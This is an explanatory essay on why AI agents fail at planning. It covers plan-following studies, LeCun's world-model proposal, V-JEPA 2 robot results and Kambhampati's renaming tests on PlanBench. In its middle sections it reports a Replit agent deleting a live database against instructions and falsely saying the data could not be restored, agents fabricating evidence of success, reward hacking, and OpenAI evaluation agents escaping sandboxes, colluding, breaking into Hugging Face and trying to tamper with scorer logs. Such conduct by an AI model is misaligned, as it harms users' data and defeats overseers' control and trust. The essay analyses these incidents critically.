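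These percentages are rough. When two people judged 100 of the household runs, the program's agreement with them was low (κ of 0.31 and 0.34), and they agreed with each other only slightly more (0.35). Departing from a plan can also be right, as when a traveller's train is cancelled.

On the household tasks, DeepSeek succeeded in 44% of runs without a plan and 48% with one in its context. When ordinary code enforced a plan, by splitting the task into subgoals and handing them to separate workers, success rose to 84%. A version that carried out several plans and kept the best result reached 92%, but it had more than one attempt at each task. Enforcing a plan helped less on software repair, where success was 38% with no plan, 36% with a plan in the context and 44% with an enforced one.

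So a model can ignore a plan in its context, just as it can ignore the instructions in CLAUDE.md. The quality of the plan also mattered little. A language model graded the household plans, and its grades had almost no correlation with success (at most 0.18). DeepSeek did well once the harness made it follow a plan, so these results don't show that the models can't produce a workable one. But the enforced version also broke the task into smaller jobs, so enforcement alone may not account for the whole gain.

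### Tool errors that agents miss or misread

In one of Zhao and colleagues' runs, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a repository, a folder whose history the program Git records. Its command to enter the folder failed without printing anything. The agent took the lack of output as success and wrote every page in the wrong place. The first error message appeared at step 23, when the agent tried to save the finished site to the repository.

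Seeing an error message doesn't always help an agent. Another task required Gemini 2.5 Pro to create a shared folder in a particular location. The agent began its command with `sudo`, which runs a command with administrator rights, and got an error saying that `sudo` was not found because the program wasn't installed. The agent took this to mean that it lacked permission, so it created the folder in the wrong location, where it set all the access rules correctly and checked them. False premises like this one were the most common cause of decisive errors, accounting for 30.7% of them.

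Both agents acted sensibly on a mistaken belief about the current state. A world model might not have helped, because a planner that starts from the wrong state will predict the wrong consequences. But an agent that predicted what the folder should contain after its command might have noticed that something was missing.

Errors are often discovered long after they occur. The median failed run lasted 27 steps. The median decisive error came at step 7, and the median first visible sign of trouble came at about step 16. In 71% of successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it. Visible error signals were about equally common in successful and failed runs (74% and 72%). The agent responded to at least one signal in 92% of successful runs, but it did so before recovery became impossible in only 37% of failed runs. The annotators knew how each run had ended, which may have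 influenced what they counted as a response.

Retries can duplicate actions. If a request worked but the confirmation never arrived, the agent or the harness may send the request again. *Loop Engineering* gives duplicate deployments and conflicting notifications as examples. Similarly, an agent that books travel could buy a second non-refundable ticket.

A second model watching a run cannot reliably warn that it is failing. Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the beginnings of runs and asked whether each had already passed the point of no return. It identified at most 28.8% of those that had. Models also have trouble finding the error afterwards. *From Faulty Claims to Incorrect Patches* (2026) cites an earlier study in which language models located fewer than 15% of the decisive errors in multi-agent runs.

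Nanda and colleagues had better results with obvious misbehaviour, such as repeatedly rereading an unchanged file. Their system inserts a short correction into the context when it detects a problem. Among runs that needed one correction, it got the agent back on track about 90% of the time, as judged by another language model. An agent counted as back on track if it stopped the particular misbehaviour and made progress over the next 15 steps, whether or not it completed the task.

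### False reports of success

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, although he had told it to make no further changes. The agent also incorrectly told him that he could not restore the data, which could have made the loss permanent if he had believed it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, publicly acknowledged the deletion and said it should never have been possible.

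False reports are common in tests as well. Zhao and colleagues found that in 26% of failed runs, agents claimed results they did not have or faked evidence for them. In 84% of these cases, the fabrication began at or after the point from which the agent never recovered, so it was usually a consequence of the failure rather than its cause. False reports still matter to users because they hide failures when somebody needs to step in.

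Other reports are wrong because the agent relies on weak evidence. *Loop Engineering* gives the example of an agent that asks a server to install a new version of a program. The server replies that it has accepted the request, and the agent reports that the new version is running, although the installation may still fail. Adding a second agent to review the work helps only if it looks at different evidence. If it starts from the same context and assumptions, it may repeat the first agent's conclusion.

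### Gaming the score and leaving the permitted scope

In all the cases so far, a more capable agent would have served its user better, but this is not true of reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high score in a way its designers did not intend. OpenAI describes a training task in which an agent was supposed to recreate a piece of software. The agent instead obtained the original, copied it and received a high reward. Rewarding such behaviour during training makes it more likely.

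The most serious known case occurred in July 2026, while OpenAI was using an evaluation called ExploitGym to measure how well several models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The agents were supposed to work separately, on isolated virtual computers. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they communicated through unauthorised channels, gained access to the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also compromised parts of OpenAI's own research infrastructure. An unreleased research model drove most of this activity.

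Many of the agents were stuck. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among those 198. OpenAI says that its agents rarely gave up, even when a task seemed impossible, and that some turned to riskier strategies as they used more reasoning.

Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI agents, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. They published the results in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood investigator, summarises their findings in a post with the same title. Within four hours, the agents had developed a cheat that worked on every ExploitGym task. The agents then spent days trying to get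 the scorer to accept their cheats, including by attempting to tamper with logs.

Some agents had read about ExploitGym online and concluded that the scorer would also check how they had obtained an answer. OpenAI's version did not check this, and most of the agents already had an answer it would have accepted, so the extra work gained them nothing. They continued the intrusion because of a mistaken belief, much like the agent that misread the message about `sudo`.

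Still, this doesn't look like a failure of competence. The agents divided up the work, shared discoveries and asked one another to wait while one of them prepared the next step, which is evidence against a general inability to plan. It doesn't establish that any single agent worked out the consequences of its actions in advance, because about 1,200 agents that try many things and share what works can achieve a lot by trial and error.

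At least one agent also showed some awareness of the limits of its task. OpenAI quotes its reasoning text, which describes the attack on Hugging Face as "arguably unauthorized" and then returns to the goal of solving the task. Reasoning text is not a perfect record of what determines a model's actions, but the possibility that the attack was unauthorized was in the agent's context and did not stop it.

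OpenAI had further trouble with agents exceeding their scope. The Associated Press reported in September 2026 that the company's agents had also probed US government sites over the summer. The same month, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after it did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

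### Leaky sandboxes or misaligned agents

LeCun blames these incidents on bad engineering by people. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Fortune in an interview (Constantin, 2026, *‘I think he’s completely deluded’*). He called the sandboxes, the isolated environments meant to contain the agents, "leaky and horribly designed" and the incidents "totally preventable".

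There is good evidence for the claim about the sandboxes. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's own report shows that the company failed to act on several warning signs before the break-in. OpenAI concedes that one of its teams had seen unauthorised communication and internet access in late May, and that the people leading the response to a related security problem in July did not know how significant the May activity was. It has since restricted internet access and is building more isolated test environments.

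Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account of the incident, likewise told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and was somewhat cautious as it mapped out what it could do.

But LeCun's claim that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" is hard to defend. OpenAI asked them to exploit particular pieces of software, and it describes what they did as misaligned with the goals of their tasks. LeCun's description fits better if "asked" means "rewarded". During a training run that contributed to the research model, OpenAI found rising rates of complex cheating, which the training then reinforced. It also believes the unauthorised communication grew out of training in which agents were allowed to work together.

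The agents could get out because the sandbox was leaky, and OpenAI's account of training suggests why they tried. Better isolation would probably have prevented the break-in. Isolation is less useful once an agent works for a customer, because a coding agent needs access to real code and a booking agent needs a way to pay. Operator and Replit's agent both caused damage using access they were supposed to have.

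OpenAI's explanation has not yet been established either. METR has called for independent investigations into questions including whether developers can trace misbehaviour to particular reinforcement learning runs and whether their planned fixes would address its causes. According to The Decoder, METR estimates that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

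## The view that agents must predict the consequences of their actions

Better isolation limits the damage an agent can do. LeCun proposes changing the agent itself so that it predicts the consequences of an action before taking it. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that in July 2026 he was still calling language models a dead end.

### LeCun's argument

His case against present agents runs in three steps:

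- An agent can act reliably only if it can predict the results of its actions.
- Language models are not built to predict the state of the world.
- Agents built on language models therefore copy behaviour from their training and break down in situations the training did not cover.

In his talk at Brown University, LeCun said that acting without predicting the consequences "might be dangerous". This is most plausible where an early action limits later ones and nobody can undo it, as when an agent buys a non-refundable ticket. It can't hold for every task, because a thermostat keeps a room warm without predicting anything.

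The claim about language models rests partly on how they work and partly on a comparison of data. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun says that a pure language model does not search through possible outcomes. He told Gamble that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in roughly 10¹⁴ bytes through the eyes. The text used to train a large language model contains about as much data and would take a person some 400,000 years to read. But one moment of vision looks much like the next, so a count of raw bytes doesn't show how much a child learns from them or how much about the world is missing from text.

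LeCun makes an exception for coding and mathematics, where he thinks reasoning is mostly manipulating symbols. This exception is large because coding agents are among the most widely used, but it probably doesn't cover everything they do. Replit's coding agent, for example, caused harm through a command to a live database.

LeCun supports the last step of the argument by describing how companies improve their models. Experts write answers to common questions and developers train the model on them, but there are always many rare questions that nobody prepared for. A system that had seemed brilliant then gives a foolish answer to a slightly different question. Reinforcement learning weakens this step because the model also learns from its own attempts, though only in environments that developers have built.

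### Planning with a world model

LeCun's alternative combines a world model *f* with a search and a cost function, which measures how far a state is from the goal. The search tries many sequences of actions inside the model and selects the one whose predicted end state is closest to the goal. The agent takes only the first action of that sequence, then observes its actual state and searches again. Engineers call this loop model-predictive control.

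Suppose a cart stands still at place 0 on a straight track and has to stop at place 3. At each step, the controller changes the speed by *a*, which is 1, 0 or −1, and the cart then moves as many places as its new speed. The state is the position *p* and speed *v*, and the world model is *f*((*p*, *v*), *a*) = (*p* + *v* + *a*, *v* + *a*). The controller tries to minimize the distance from place 3 plus the speed, |*p* − 3| + |*v*|.

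Over four steps, the planner has 3⁴ = 81 action sequences to compare. Only one has a predicted cost of zero: speed up, keep that speed for two steps, then slow down. Its predicted states are (1, 1), (2, 1), (3, 1) and (3, 0).

The controller speeds up, but somebody bumps the cart and it ends up at place 2 instead of place 1, still at speed 1. If the controller carried out the rest of the old plan, the cart would stop at place 4. When the controller searches again from (2, 1), it finds that keeping the speed for one step and then slowing down stops the cart at place 3.

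A trained policy could also have stopped there if its training had covered bumps like this one. The planner can stop without that training, provided *f* is accurate. This is the main attraction of LeCun's design, since developers can't foresee every bump.

The search looks for the actions that minimize the cost function, so that function has to include everything that matters. If it included only an agent's score on a test, an agent with an excellent world model could plan how to cheat. Better prediction therefore does more to fix incompetence than to fix misdirected skill, which OpenAI's agents showed in July.

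Others use "world model" more broadly than LeCun does. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) lists video generators, learned simulators and models that predict observations and actions together, as well as predictive models of the kind LeCun means. Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive of LeCun's company AMI Labs, predicted that within six months every company would call itself a world-model company to raise money, according to Financial Express' *AI godfather Yann LeCun’s AMI Labs raises $1 billion funding*.

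### Planning at several levels

The cart's planner could compare all 81 sequences. With 20 steps there would be about 3.5 billion, and a trip to Paris involves far more steps than that, with far more than three possible actions. Small errors in *f* also add up when each prediction starts from the previous one.

Hierarchical planning is meant to deal with both problems, because a level that leaves out most details can predict further ahead. LeCun compares this to the sciences, where nobody uses chemistry to explain human behaviour.

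Programmers can write such levels by hand for a narrow job, but LeCun said in 2024 that getting a system to learn them for itself was unsolved. The system would have to learn which details it can safely drop at each level, and a high-level step is useless if no sequence of lower-level actions can carry it out. For example, a top-level plan to "catch the noon flight" must somehow reflect how long the taxi takes. The system must also choose which level suits a given problem, which LeCun described to Manyika as "a different story".

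### Predicting in an abstract representation

We can write down equations for the cart but not for a kitchen or a street, so LeCun wants to learn *f* from video. He told Gamble that he had worked on this for over 15 years and had essentially failed for the first 10 because he was trying to predict every pixel.

His example is a pen balanced upright on a hand. People can predict that it will fall when the hand lets go, but not in which direction. A model trained to predict the exact next frame has to guess at details that the video doesn't determine.

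LeCun's answer is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder *E*, turns a video into a list of numbers called a representation. A second network, the predictor *P*, predicts the representation of a hidden part of the video from the representation of the rest. Training minimizes the difference between *P*(*E*(*x*)) and *E*(*y*) for the hidden parts, where *x* is the video with parts hidden and *y* is the whole video. The encoder can leave out unpredictable details, such as the direction in which the pen falls, and keep the fact that it falls.

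If the encoder gives the same numbers for every video, the predictor is always right but has learned nothing. Developers call this collapse. Meta's V-JEPA 2 avoids it by computing the target *E*(*y*) with a slowly updated copy of the encoder, which training doesn't adjust directly.

### V-JEPA 2 on a robot arm

The best-documented test of this approach on a robot is *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025), whose many authors include LeCun. The team first trained an encoder of up to 1 billion parameters on more than 1 million hours of internet video. They then froze it and trained a new predictor of about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of video of a robot arm, with records of its movements. The recordings were not labelled with the task or whether the robot succeeded. The new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, predicts the next representation from the current one and a movement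 of the arm.

The researchers gave the robot a picture of the goal, such as a gripper closed around a cup. The planner sampled possible movements, predicted the result of each, and measured the distance between the predicted representation and that of the goal picture. It drew new samples around the best movements and repeated this several times. The robot then made one movement, and the planner started again.

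Assran and colleagues tested their model on robot arms in two labs that did not appear in the training data, running each task ten times in each lab. They compared it with Octo, which learns by imitating recorded actions. Octo's developers had trained it on over 1 million robot runs, and Assran and colleagues trained it further on the collection that their own 62 hours came from.

| Task | V-JEPA 2-AC | Octo |
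|---|---|---|
| Reach a point | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 65% | 15% |
| Grasp a box | 25% | 0% |
| Move while holding a cup | 75% | 15% |
| Move while holding a box | 75% | 70% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 80% | 15% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 65% | 10% |

These results fit LeCun's argument that a planner handles a new place better than an imitator does. But the two systems also used different data to learn to interpret images, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of planning.

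Planning with a world model was also not enough on its own. In one of the labs, the researchers ran the same kind of search with Cosmos, an Nvidia model that predicts video. It never succeeded in picking up and placing an object, and it took four minutes to choose each action, compared with 16 seconds for V-JEPA 2-AC, which considered ten times as many samples per round. This supports LeCun's preference for abstract representations over generated video, at least for planning at a usable speed.

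The robot did little long-range planning. In the comparison with Cosmos, both planners looked only one action ahead. For picking and placing, the researchers did the high-level planning themselves by supplying two intermediate pictures, one of the object in the gripper and one of it near its destination. The system switched between goals after a fixed number of steps. Oddly, the robot did better at this task than at grasping alone, for which it had only one picture, so the intermediate pictures may have helped a good deal.

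Assran and colleagues also moved the camera by hand until they found a position that worked. They acknowledge that picking and placing without intermediate pictures would require longer planning, and that predictions get worse over longer sequences. LeCun's own kind of model therefore has a problem similar to the one he attributes to language models, in which he says errors grow exponentially.

### Whether trained agents already contain world models

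The argument so far assumes that an agent has a world model only if somebody builds one in. In 1991, the roboticist Rodney Brooks argued that an agent doesn't need one, because it can keep looking at the world and reacting. Training may also produce a world model inside the policy without anyone intending it.

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove that, under certain conditions, an agent must be able to predict the consequences of its actions. They consider an agent that can pursue many goals, each a sequence of up to *n* subgoals or a choice between such sequences. For every goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance, where δ is its failure rate. An observer can then use the agent's choices alone to work out how its environment behaves.

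The proof uses choices between two incompatible goals. Suppose a bus connects with a train nine times out of ten. An observer asks the agent to take that bus repeatedly and choose one of two goals, making the connection at most *k* times or making it more than *k* times. The agent must commit to a goal with its first action. When *k* is low, a competent agent chooses "more than *k*", and when *k* is high, it chooses "at most *k*". The value at which it switches shows how often it expects the connection to work.

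Let *P* be the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, and *P̂* the estimate from the agent's choices. Richens and colleagues show that

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*n* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For the bus, *P* is 0.9. If the agent has a failure rate of 0.1 and handles goals with up to 11 subgoals, the estimate is off by at most 0.14. With up to 101 subgoals, the largest possible error falls to about 0.045. An agent that handles longer goals must therefore contain more accurate information about its world.

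This does not apply to agents that pursue only immediate results. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can act perfectly even when the probabilities of its actions' outcomes cannot be inferred from its choices, so the argument does not show that a thermostat must predict the consequences of its actions.

A version of the method was also tested on small artificial environments with 20 states and 5 actions. It recovered them with a low average error, even though the agents failed completely at some goals, which broke the theorem's conditions.

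The theorem supports LeCun's view that general agents need world models, but it undermines the assumption that they need a special architecture to learn them. Richens and colleagues see it as a reason to build explicit world models, since an agent can't avoid learning one.

We can infer less from the theorem about today's agents. It assumes an agent that is already competent at a wide range of goals, and critics deny that today's agents are. It also proves only that the policy contains the information, not that the agent uses it to plan. And it assumes that the agent sees the whole state, that its choices involve no chance, and that it can get from any state to any other. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the result to agents that choose partly at random and see only part of their environment, as most language-model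 agents do. But it still assumes that every state is reachable from every other, which excludes permanent mistakes, such as deleting a database with no backup, where prediction matters most.

#### A taxi driver without a map

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) looked for a world model in networks trained only to predict sequences. They trained small language models on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan, without giving them a map. Each sequence began with the start and destination, followed by directions such as "north, north-east, east". One model was trained on shortest routes, one on slightly varied shortest routes, and one on random wandering.

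Between 96% and 99% of the models' routes were valid, and 97% of the routes from the model trained on shortest paths were as short as possible.

Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the models treated two routes to the same place alike. A taxi bound for a given address should have the same valid onward routes whether it reaches a corner from the north or from the west. On a scale where a true map scores 1, the model trained on shortest routes scored 0.10 and the one trained on random wandering scored 0.50. The map the researchers drew from the random-wandering model's routes had streets pointing in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

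The researchers tested how the model trained on shortest routes handled detours by giving each turn a 1% chance of being replaced with the legal turn the model rated least likely. The share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. With a 10% chance, it fell to 6%. This illustrates LeCun's argument, since the model had learned how good drivers behave but often failed when something pushed it off their routes.

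The model trained on random wandering did much better, with 51% of routes still valid when the chance of such a detour was 75%. Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined this model's internal activity in *World Modeling in Transformers* and concluded that the model does contain an accurate map. For 99.6% of intersections, they could tell from this activity where the taxi was with at least 90% accuracy. They also altered the activity so that the model would place the taxi at a different corner. In 93% of 200 test cases, the model then chose the right turn for the new corner, versus 8% when they used the pattern for a random corner.

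Beckmann and colleagues trace the errors to the model losing track of its location on the map. The model stores intersections as overlapping patterns. Its training rarely includes being far from the destination late in a journey. In that situation, the pattern for its true location weakens, and the model may use the pattern for another intersection instead. When the researchers strengthened the correct pattern, success on the detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, so losing track of its location explains some of the failures but perhaps not all.

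This defence doesn't extend to the models trained on good routes. The same test reliably identified only 12.7% and 17.1% of intersections in those models. The models also differed in how much data they had, and one was smaller, so the routes may not be the whole explanation. Still, a model can seemingly learn to copy expert journeys without learning the map, while training on aimless journeys forces it to learn where the streets go.

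LeCun's premise is therefore too strong. Predicting sequences can give a model an accurate map of its world, but a model can perform well without one, or have one and not use it reliably. The models in these experiments were small and trained only on directions, so the results are only suggestive for the much larger models in current agents. Vafa and colleagues also tested GPT-4, which is now old, on seating puzzles. It solved every fully specified puzzle but scored only 0.21 when they checked whether it treated equivalent descriptions alike.

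### Predicting consequences in words

One reply to LeCun is that language models predict consequences in their written reasoning. Before the edit to auth.ts, for example, a model might write that the new comparison will make logins expire exactly at the time limit, so the three tests will pass. The model is then predicting the next state from the current state and an action, which is what a world model does by LeCun's definition. If it does this for several edits and picks the best, it is also searching.

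LeCun told Gamble that such reasoning is "a very, very inefficient way" to get these systems to approach real reasoning. In his conversation with Manyika, he accepts that a system can search by generating many candidates and having a second network rate them, but says such a system is no longer a pure language model. By that standard, few people who build agents are defending pure language models. His complaint about inefficiency is also quite different from his claim to Gamble that language models are "completely incapable" of predicting consequences.

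It is less certain whether the written predictions are accurate and whether they determine what the agent does. Oota and colleagues found that agents often departed from plans in their own context, so an agent might also write down a correct prediction and ignore it. To test this directly, researchers could record what an agent expects from each action, compare that with the result, and then alter the written prediction to see whether the action changes.

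### What LeCun's route has produced

Nobody has built a general agent by LeCun's route either. AMI Labs raised $1.03 billion in March 2026, when it had no product and no research results in its own name, according to LeMagIT's *Modèles monde*. The previous December, LeCun and some of the engineers who joined him had published VL-JEPA, which is useful for answering questions about images but doesn't plan. It answers them about as well as the best models of a similar size, with 2.85 times fewer decoding operations.

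By September, the company was still in a "research and building phase" and not discussing product plans, according to Michael Rabbat, its vice-president of world models and one of V-JEPA 2's authors. His conference remarks were reported by TechCrunch and summarized in ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026). LeCun's H-JEPA may be a step towards learned hierarchical planning, but getting the design to work is still a long way from building a general agent.

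This is weak evidence against LeCun, since LeBrun said from the start that AMI would begin with fundamental research. At Brown, LeCun said that within five years, at best, people might be convinced that they were on a good path to human-level intelligence. But no working example supports his claim that prediction is the only way to build reliable agents. V-JEPA 2-AC failed to place a cup in one trial out of five, even though people chose the intermediate goals.

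Success with robots might also not carry over to the agents companies sell now. AMI's stated interests are industrial control, automation, robotics, wearable devices and healthcare. An agent that books travel must predict what an airline's website will do with a half-finished payment, and an agent that maintains software must predict what a command will do to a customer's data. A million hours of video contains very little that would help with either prediction.

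## The view that language models recall plans instead of making them

Kambhampati also doubts that language models plan, but unlike LeCun he would still use them to generate plans, which a separate program would check. Researchers in his field, automated planning, write problems in a formal language so that a program can check whether a plan works.

### The argument from approximate retrieval

A language model spends about the same amount of computation on each token, however hard the question is, but some planning problems need far more search than others. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) imagine asking a model whether a theorem follows from a set of logical axioms. No procedure can settle every such question in finite time, yet the model will answer yes or no as quickly as it answers anything else. They conclude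 that the model can't be doing principled reasoning.

This argument works best against a model that answers immediately. A model that writes out its reasoning can use more tokens, and so more computation, on a harder problem. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that step-by-step prompts and training change the original question. That may be so, but people who use agents care about what the trained system can do, including when it writes out its reasoning.

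Kambhampati argues that language models produce correct plans through approximate retrieval, not planning. The two are hard to tell apart because a recalled plan can be identical to a computed one. He compares this to the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The question may have tested reasoning when it was new, but now it mostly tests whether candidates have studied lists of interview questions, and a language model's training data includes more of those lists than any candidate has read.

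Kambhampati therefore gives little weight to two common demonstrations of planning. In one, developers train a model further on solved planning problems and its score goes up. He says this only converts planning into retrieval. In the other, a person keeps prompting the model until its plan is right. Kambhampati compares this to Clever Hans, the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's reactions. A person who knows what a correct plan looks like can steer the model to one without meaning to.

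The point about Clever Hans is a good one, but the point about training doesn't show that models only recall plans. Chess players also turn slow calculation into quick recognition as they practise, and nobody concludes that they can't calculate. Testing whether they can requires a position in which recognition is little help.

### The renaming test

Planning researchers can do something similar by changing the names in a problem. They usually write problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), in which a state *s* is a set of facts. Each action *a* comes with three lists: the facts it requires, pre(*a*), the facts it makes true, add(*a*), and the facts it makes false, del(*a*). The agent may take the action only if every fact in pre(*a*) is in *s*, and the next state is then

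*f*(*s*, *a*) = (*s* without del(*a*)) ∪ add(*a*)

This *f* is a complete and exact world model, and the problem file supplies it. The solver only has to find a plan whose final state contains all the goal facts.

In Blocksworld, the standard teaching example, a robot hand moves blocks one at a time. Suppose block C sits on block A, block B is next to them on the table, and the goal is A on B and B on C. A solver that completes one half of the goal before starting the other will have to undo the first half. If it puts A on B first, it must take A off again to move B. If it puts B on C first, A is at the bottom of the pile, and B and C must come off before it can move. The shortest plan moves C to the table, then puts B on C and A on B. It takes six actions, because lifting a block and setting it down count separately.

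The "Mystery" version of Blocksworld in *PlanBench* (2022) renames the actions and conditions. Picking up a block becomes "attack", which requires "province", "planet" and "harmony". These stand for the block being clear, the block being on the table and the hand being empty. A stricter version uses random strings, like the invented ones in the last column of the table.

| Step | Ordinary names | Mystery names | Random strings |
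|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | feast C from A | wob3 q7 m2 |
| 2 | put down C | succumb C | kel9 q7 |
| 3 | pick up B | attack B | ruz1 t8 |
| 4 | stack B on C | overcome B from C | dap5 t8 q7 |
| 5 | pick up A | attack A | ruz1 m2 |
| 6 | stack A on B | overcome A from B | dap5 m2 t8 |

All three columns show the same plan. If σ replaces each name with a different new one, then *a*₁, …, *a*ₙ solves a problem *P* exactly when σ(*a*₁), …, σ(*a*ₙ) solves σ(*P*). A classical planner, a program that searches through states by following the formal rules, performs equally well on *P* and σ(*P*). A model that reconstructs plans from text about stacking blocks should do much worse on σ(*P*), because hardly any text describes attacking a block that has province.

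A drop in performance after renaming shows that a model uses the names, but not that it uses only the names. People would also find the Mystery version harder, especially as its words suggest the wrong meanings. A model that still does well after the renaming can't be looking plans up by name, though it might still recognise a familiar puzzle from its structure.

### GPT-4 and o1 on PlanBench

Kambhampati's group ran this test on a series of models, using 600 problems with three to five blocks. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that GPT-4 solved 210 of them with ordinary names and one with Mystery names. The best of the other conventional models, Llama 3.1 405B, fell from 376 to five. When the researchers told GPT-4 how to translate the Mystery words back into ordinary ones, it still solved only 10%. These results are strong evidence for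 the recall view for models of that generation.

OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, was trained with reinforcement learning to write out long reasoning before it answers. It solved 587 of the 600 ordinary problems, 317 when they used Mystery names and 224 when they used random strings. Within about a week of its release, the group that designed the test described o1 as apparently trained to be "an approximate reasoner", unlike the approximate retrievers before it.

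But o1-preview was not dependable. It solved only 23.6% of 110 larger problems that needed at least 20 steps, even though these used ordinary names. Valmeekam and colleagues also made 100 problems impossible by adding a contradictory goal. The model recognised 27 of them as impossible and produced a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54. When random strings replaced the ordinary names, it declared 11.5% of the solvable problems impossible. Fast Downward, a classical planner, solved all 600 original problems in about a quarter of a second each.

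Kambhampati, Stechly and Valmeekam (2025) then offered a new account of reasoning models. In *(How) Do Reasoning Models Reason?*, they argue that reinforcement learning is "iteratively compiling reasoning into retrieval". Training rewards the attempts that a checker accepts, so the model gradually learns some of what the checker accepts and its first guesses improve. They write that "the jury is still out" on whether these models have moved beyond approximate retrieval.

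This is a reasonable description of the training, but it makes the recall view harder to test. If any skill a model acquires through practice counts as retrieval, then no success can count as planning. The view can still be tested to some extent because it predicts where models will fail. Kambhampati and colleagues say that a model trained on problems of a certain size quickly gets worse at larger ones, and o1-preview did get worse as problems grew.

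### LLM-Modulo

Kambhampati's remedy does not depend on how the model arrives at its suggestions. In an LLM-Modulo system, the model proposes a plan for a problem, and the system translates the plan into the form each of several critics needs. "Hard" critics check correctness, such as whether each action is possible and whether the plan stays within budget, while "soft" critics evaluate style and preference. A controller combines their criticisms into a new prompt, and the model tries again. The loop ends when the plan passes every hard critic or the system reaches its limit on attempts.

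For a trip to Paris, one critic could add up the prices and another could compare the arrival time with the time of the meeting. If the model proposed a train that arrived at half past three, the second critic would reject it and could report that it arrived too late for the meeting. The model might then propose a flight.

Checking a formal plan is much easier than finding one. A validator called VAL starts from the initial state, confirms that the first action's requirements hold, and computes the next state with *f*. It repeats this for each action, then compares the final state with the goal. The three-block plan takes six short checks. If the validator makes no mistakes, every plan the system outputs is correct according to the rules it was given. But the system may fail to find a plan that exists, because the validator can only approve plans the model proposes.

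In early results, Kambhampati and colleagues report that up to 15 rounds of feedback from VAL raised success to 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in Logistics, a delivery problem. With Mystery names, success reached only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed anything plausible. Fifteen independent attempts, each with a 35% chance of success (roughly GPT-4's rate on ordinary Blocksworld), would solve 1 − 0.65¹⁵, or 99.8%, of the problems. The 82% result suggests that the model kept failing on the same problems, even after being told what was wrong.

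The group also applied the scheme to a travel-planning benchmark, where the best previous methods with GPT-3.5 Turbo had produced an acceptable plan only 0.7% of the time. Automated critics raised performance about sixfold, but most trips still had no acceptable plan. The language model could write several of the critics and, with light supervision, list which ones the task needed.

A simpler design would have the model check its own plans. Kambhampati doubts that this helps, because checking is easier than solving only for a system that actually works out the answer. In his group's experiments on graph colouring, where linked points must receive different colours, GPT-4 was no better at checking solutions than at finding them. Asking it to criticise its own answers made the results worse, because it rejected correct colourings it had already produced. Newer models may well check their work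 better, but they still can't guarantee that a plan is correct, as a sound validator can.

### New problems with the names removed

There is now much stronger evidence against the recall view. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) tested models on 360 tasks, 45 for each of eight kinds of problem from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The tasks were newly generated, so the models could not have seen the solutions. Some were far larger than any of PlanBench's 600 tasks, with up to 477 blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps. The paper was first posted in November 2025 and has since been revised to include newer models.

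Each model received the PDDL files, two worked examples from other kinds of problem and a list of common mistakes to avoid. It had one attempt per task and no tools, and VAL checked the result. The researchers then repeated the experiment with every action, fact and object renamed to a random string. For comparison, they gave three classical planners 30 minutes per task.

| System | Solved, ordinary names | Solved, random strings |
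|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |
| DecStar (planner) | 227 | 227 |
| LAMA (planner) | 204 | 204 |

GPT-4.1 behaves as the recall view predicts, since it solves no tasks after renaming. GPT-5 loses about a quarter of its successes, so the original names helped it a good deal, but it still solves 152 tasks without them. Gemini 3.1 Pro loses only 14 of its 245 successes and finishes three tasks behind the best classical planner.

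#### Did the model recognise the puzzles?

Replacing a puzzle's names with random strings leaves its structure intact, so a model might still recognise it, as a chess player would recognise chess with renamed pieces. Corrêa and colleagues looked for signs of such recognition in the reasoning text that the Gemini models make available. Gemini 3.1 Pro consistently identified four of the eight disguised domains and never identified the other four.

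If the model solved disguised problems by recognising them and recalling how to solve them, renaming should have lowered its performance more in the domains it did not recognise.

| Domain | Recognised? | Gemini 3.1 Pro, ordinary names | Gemini 3.1 Pro, random strings | Scorpion Maidu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
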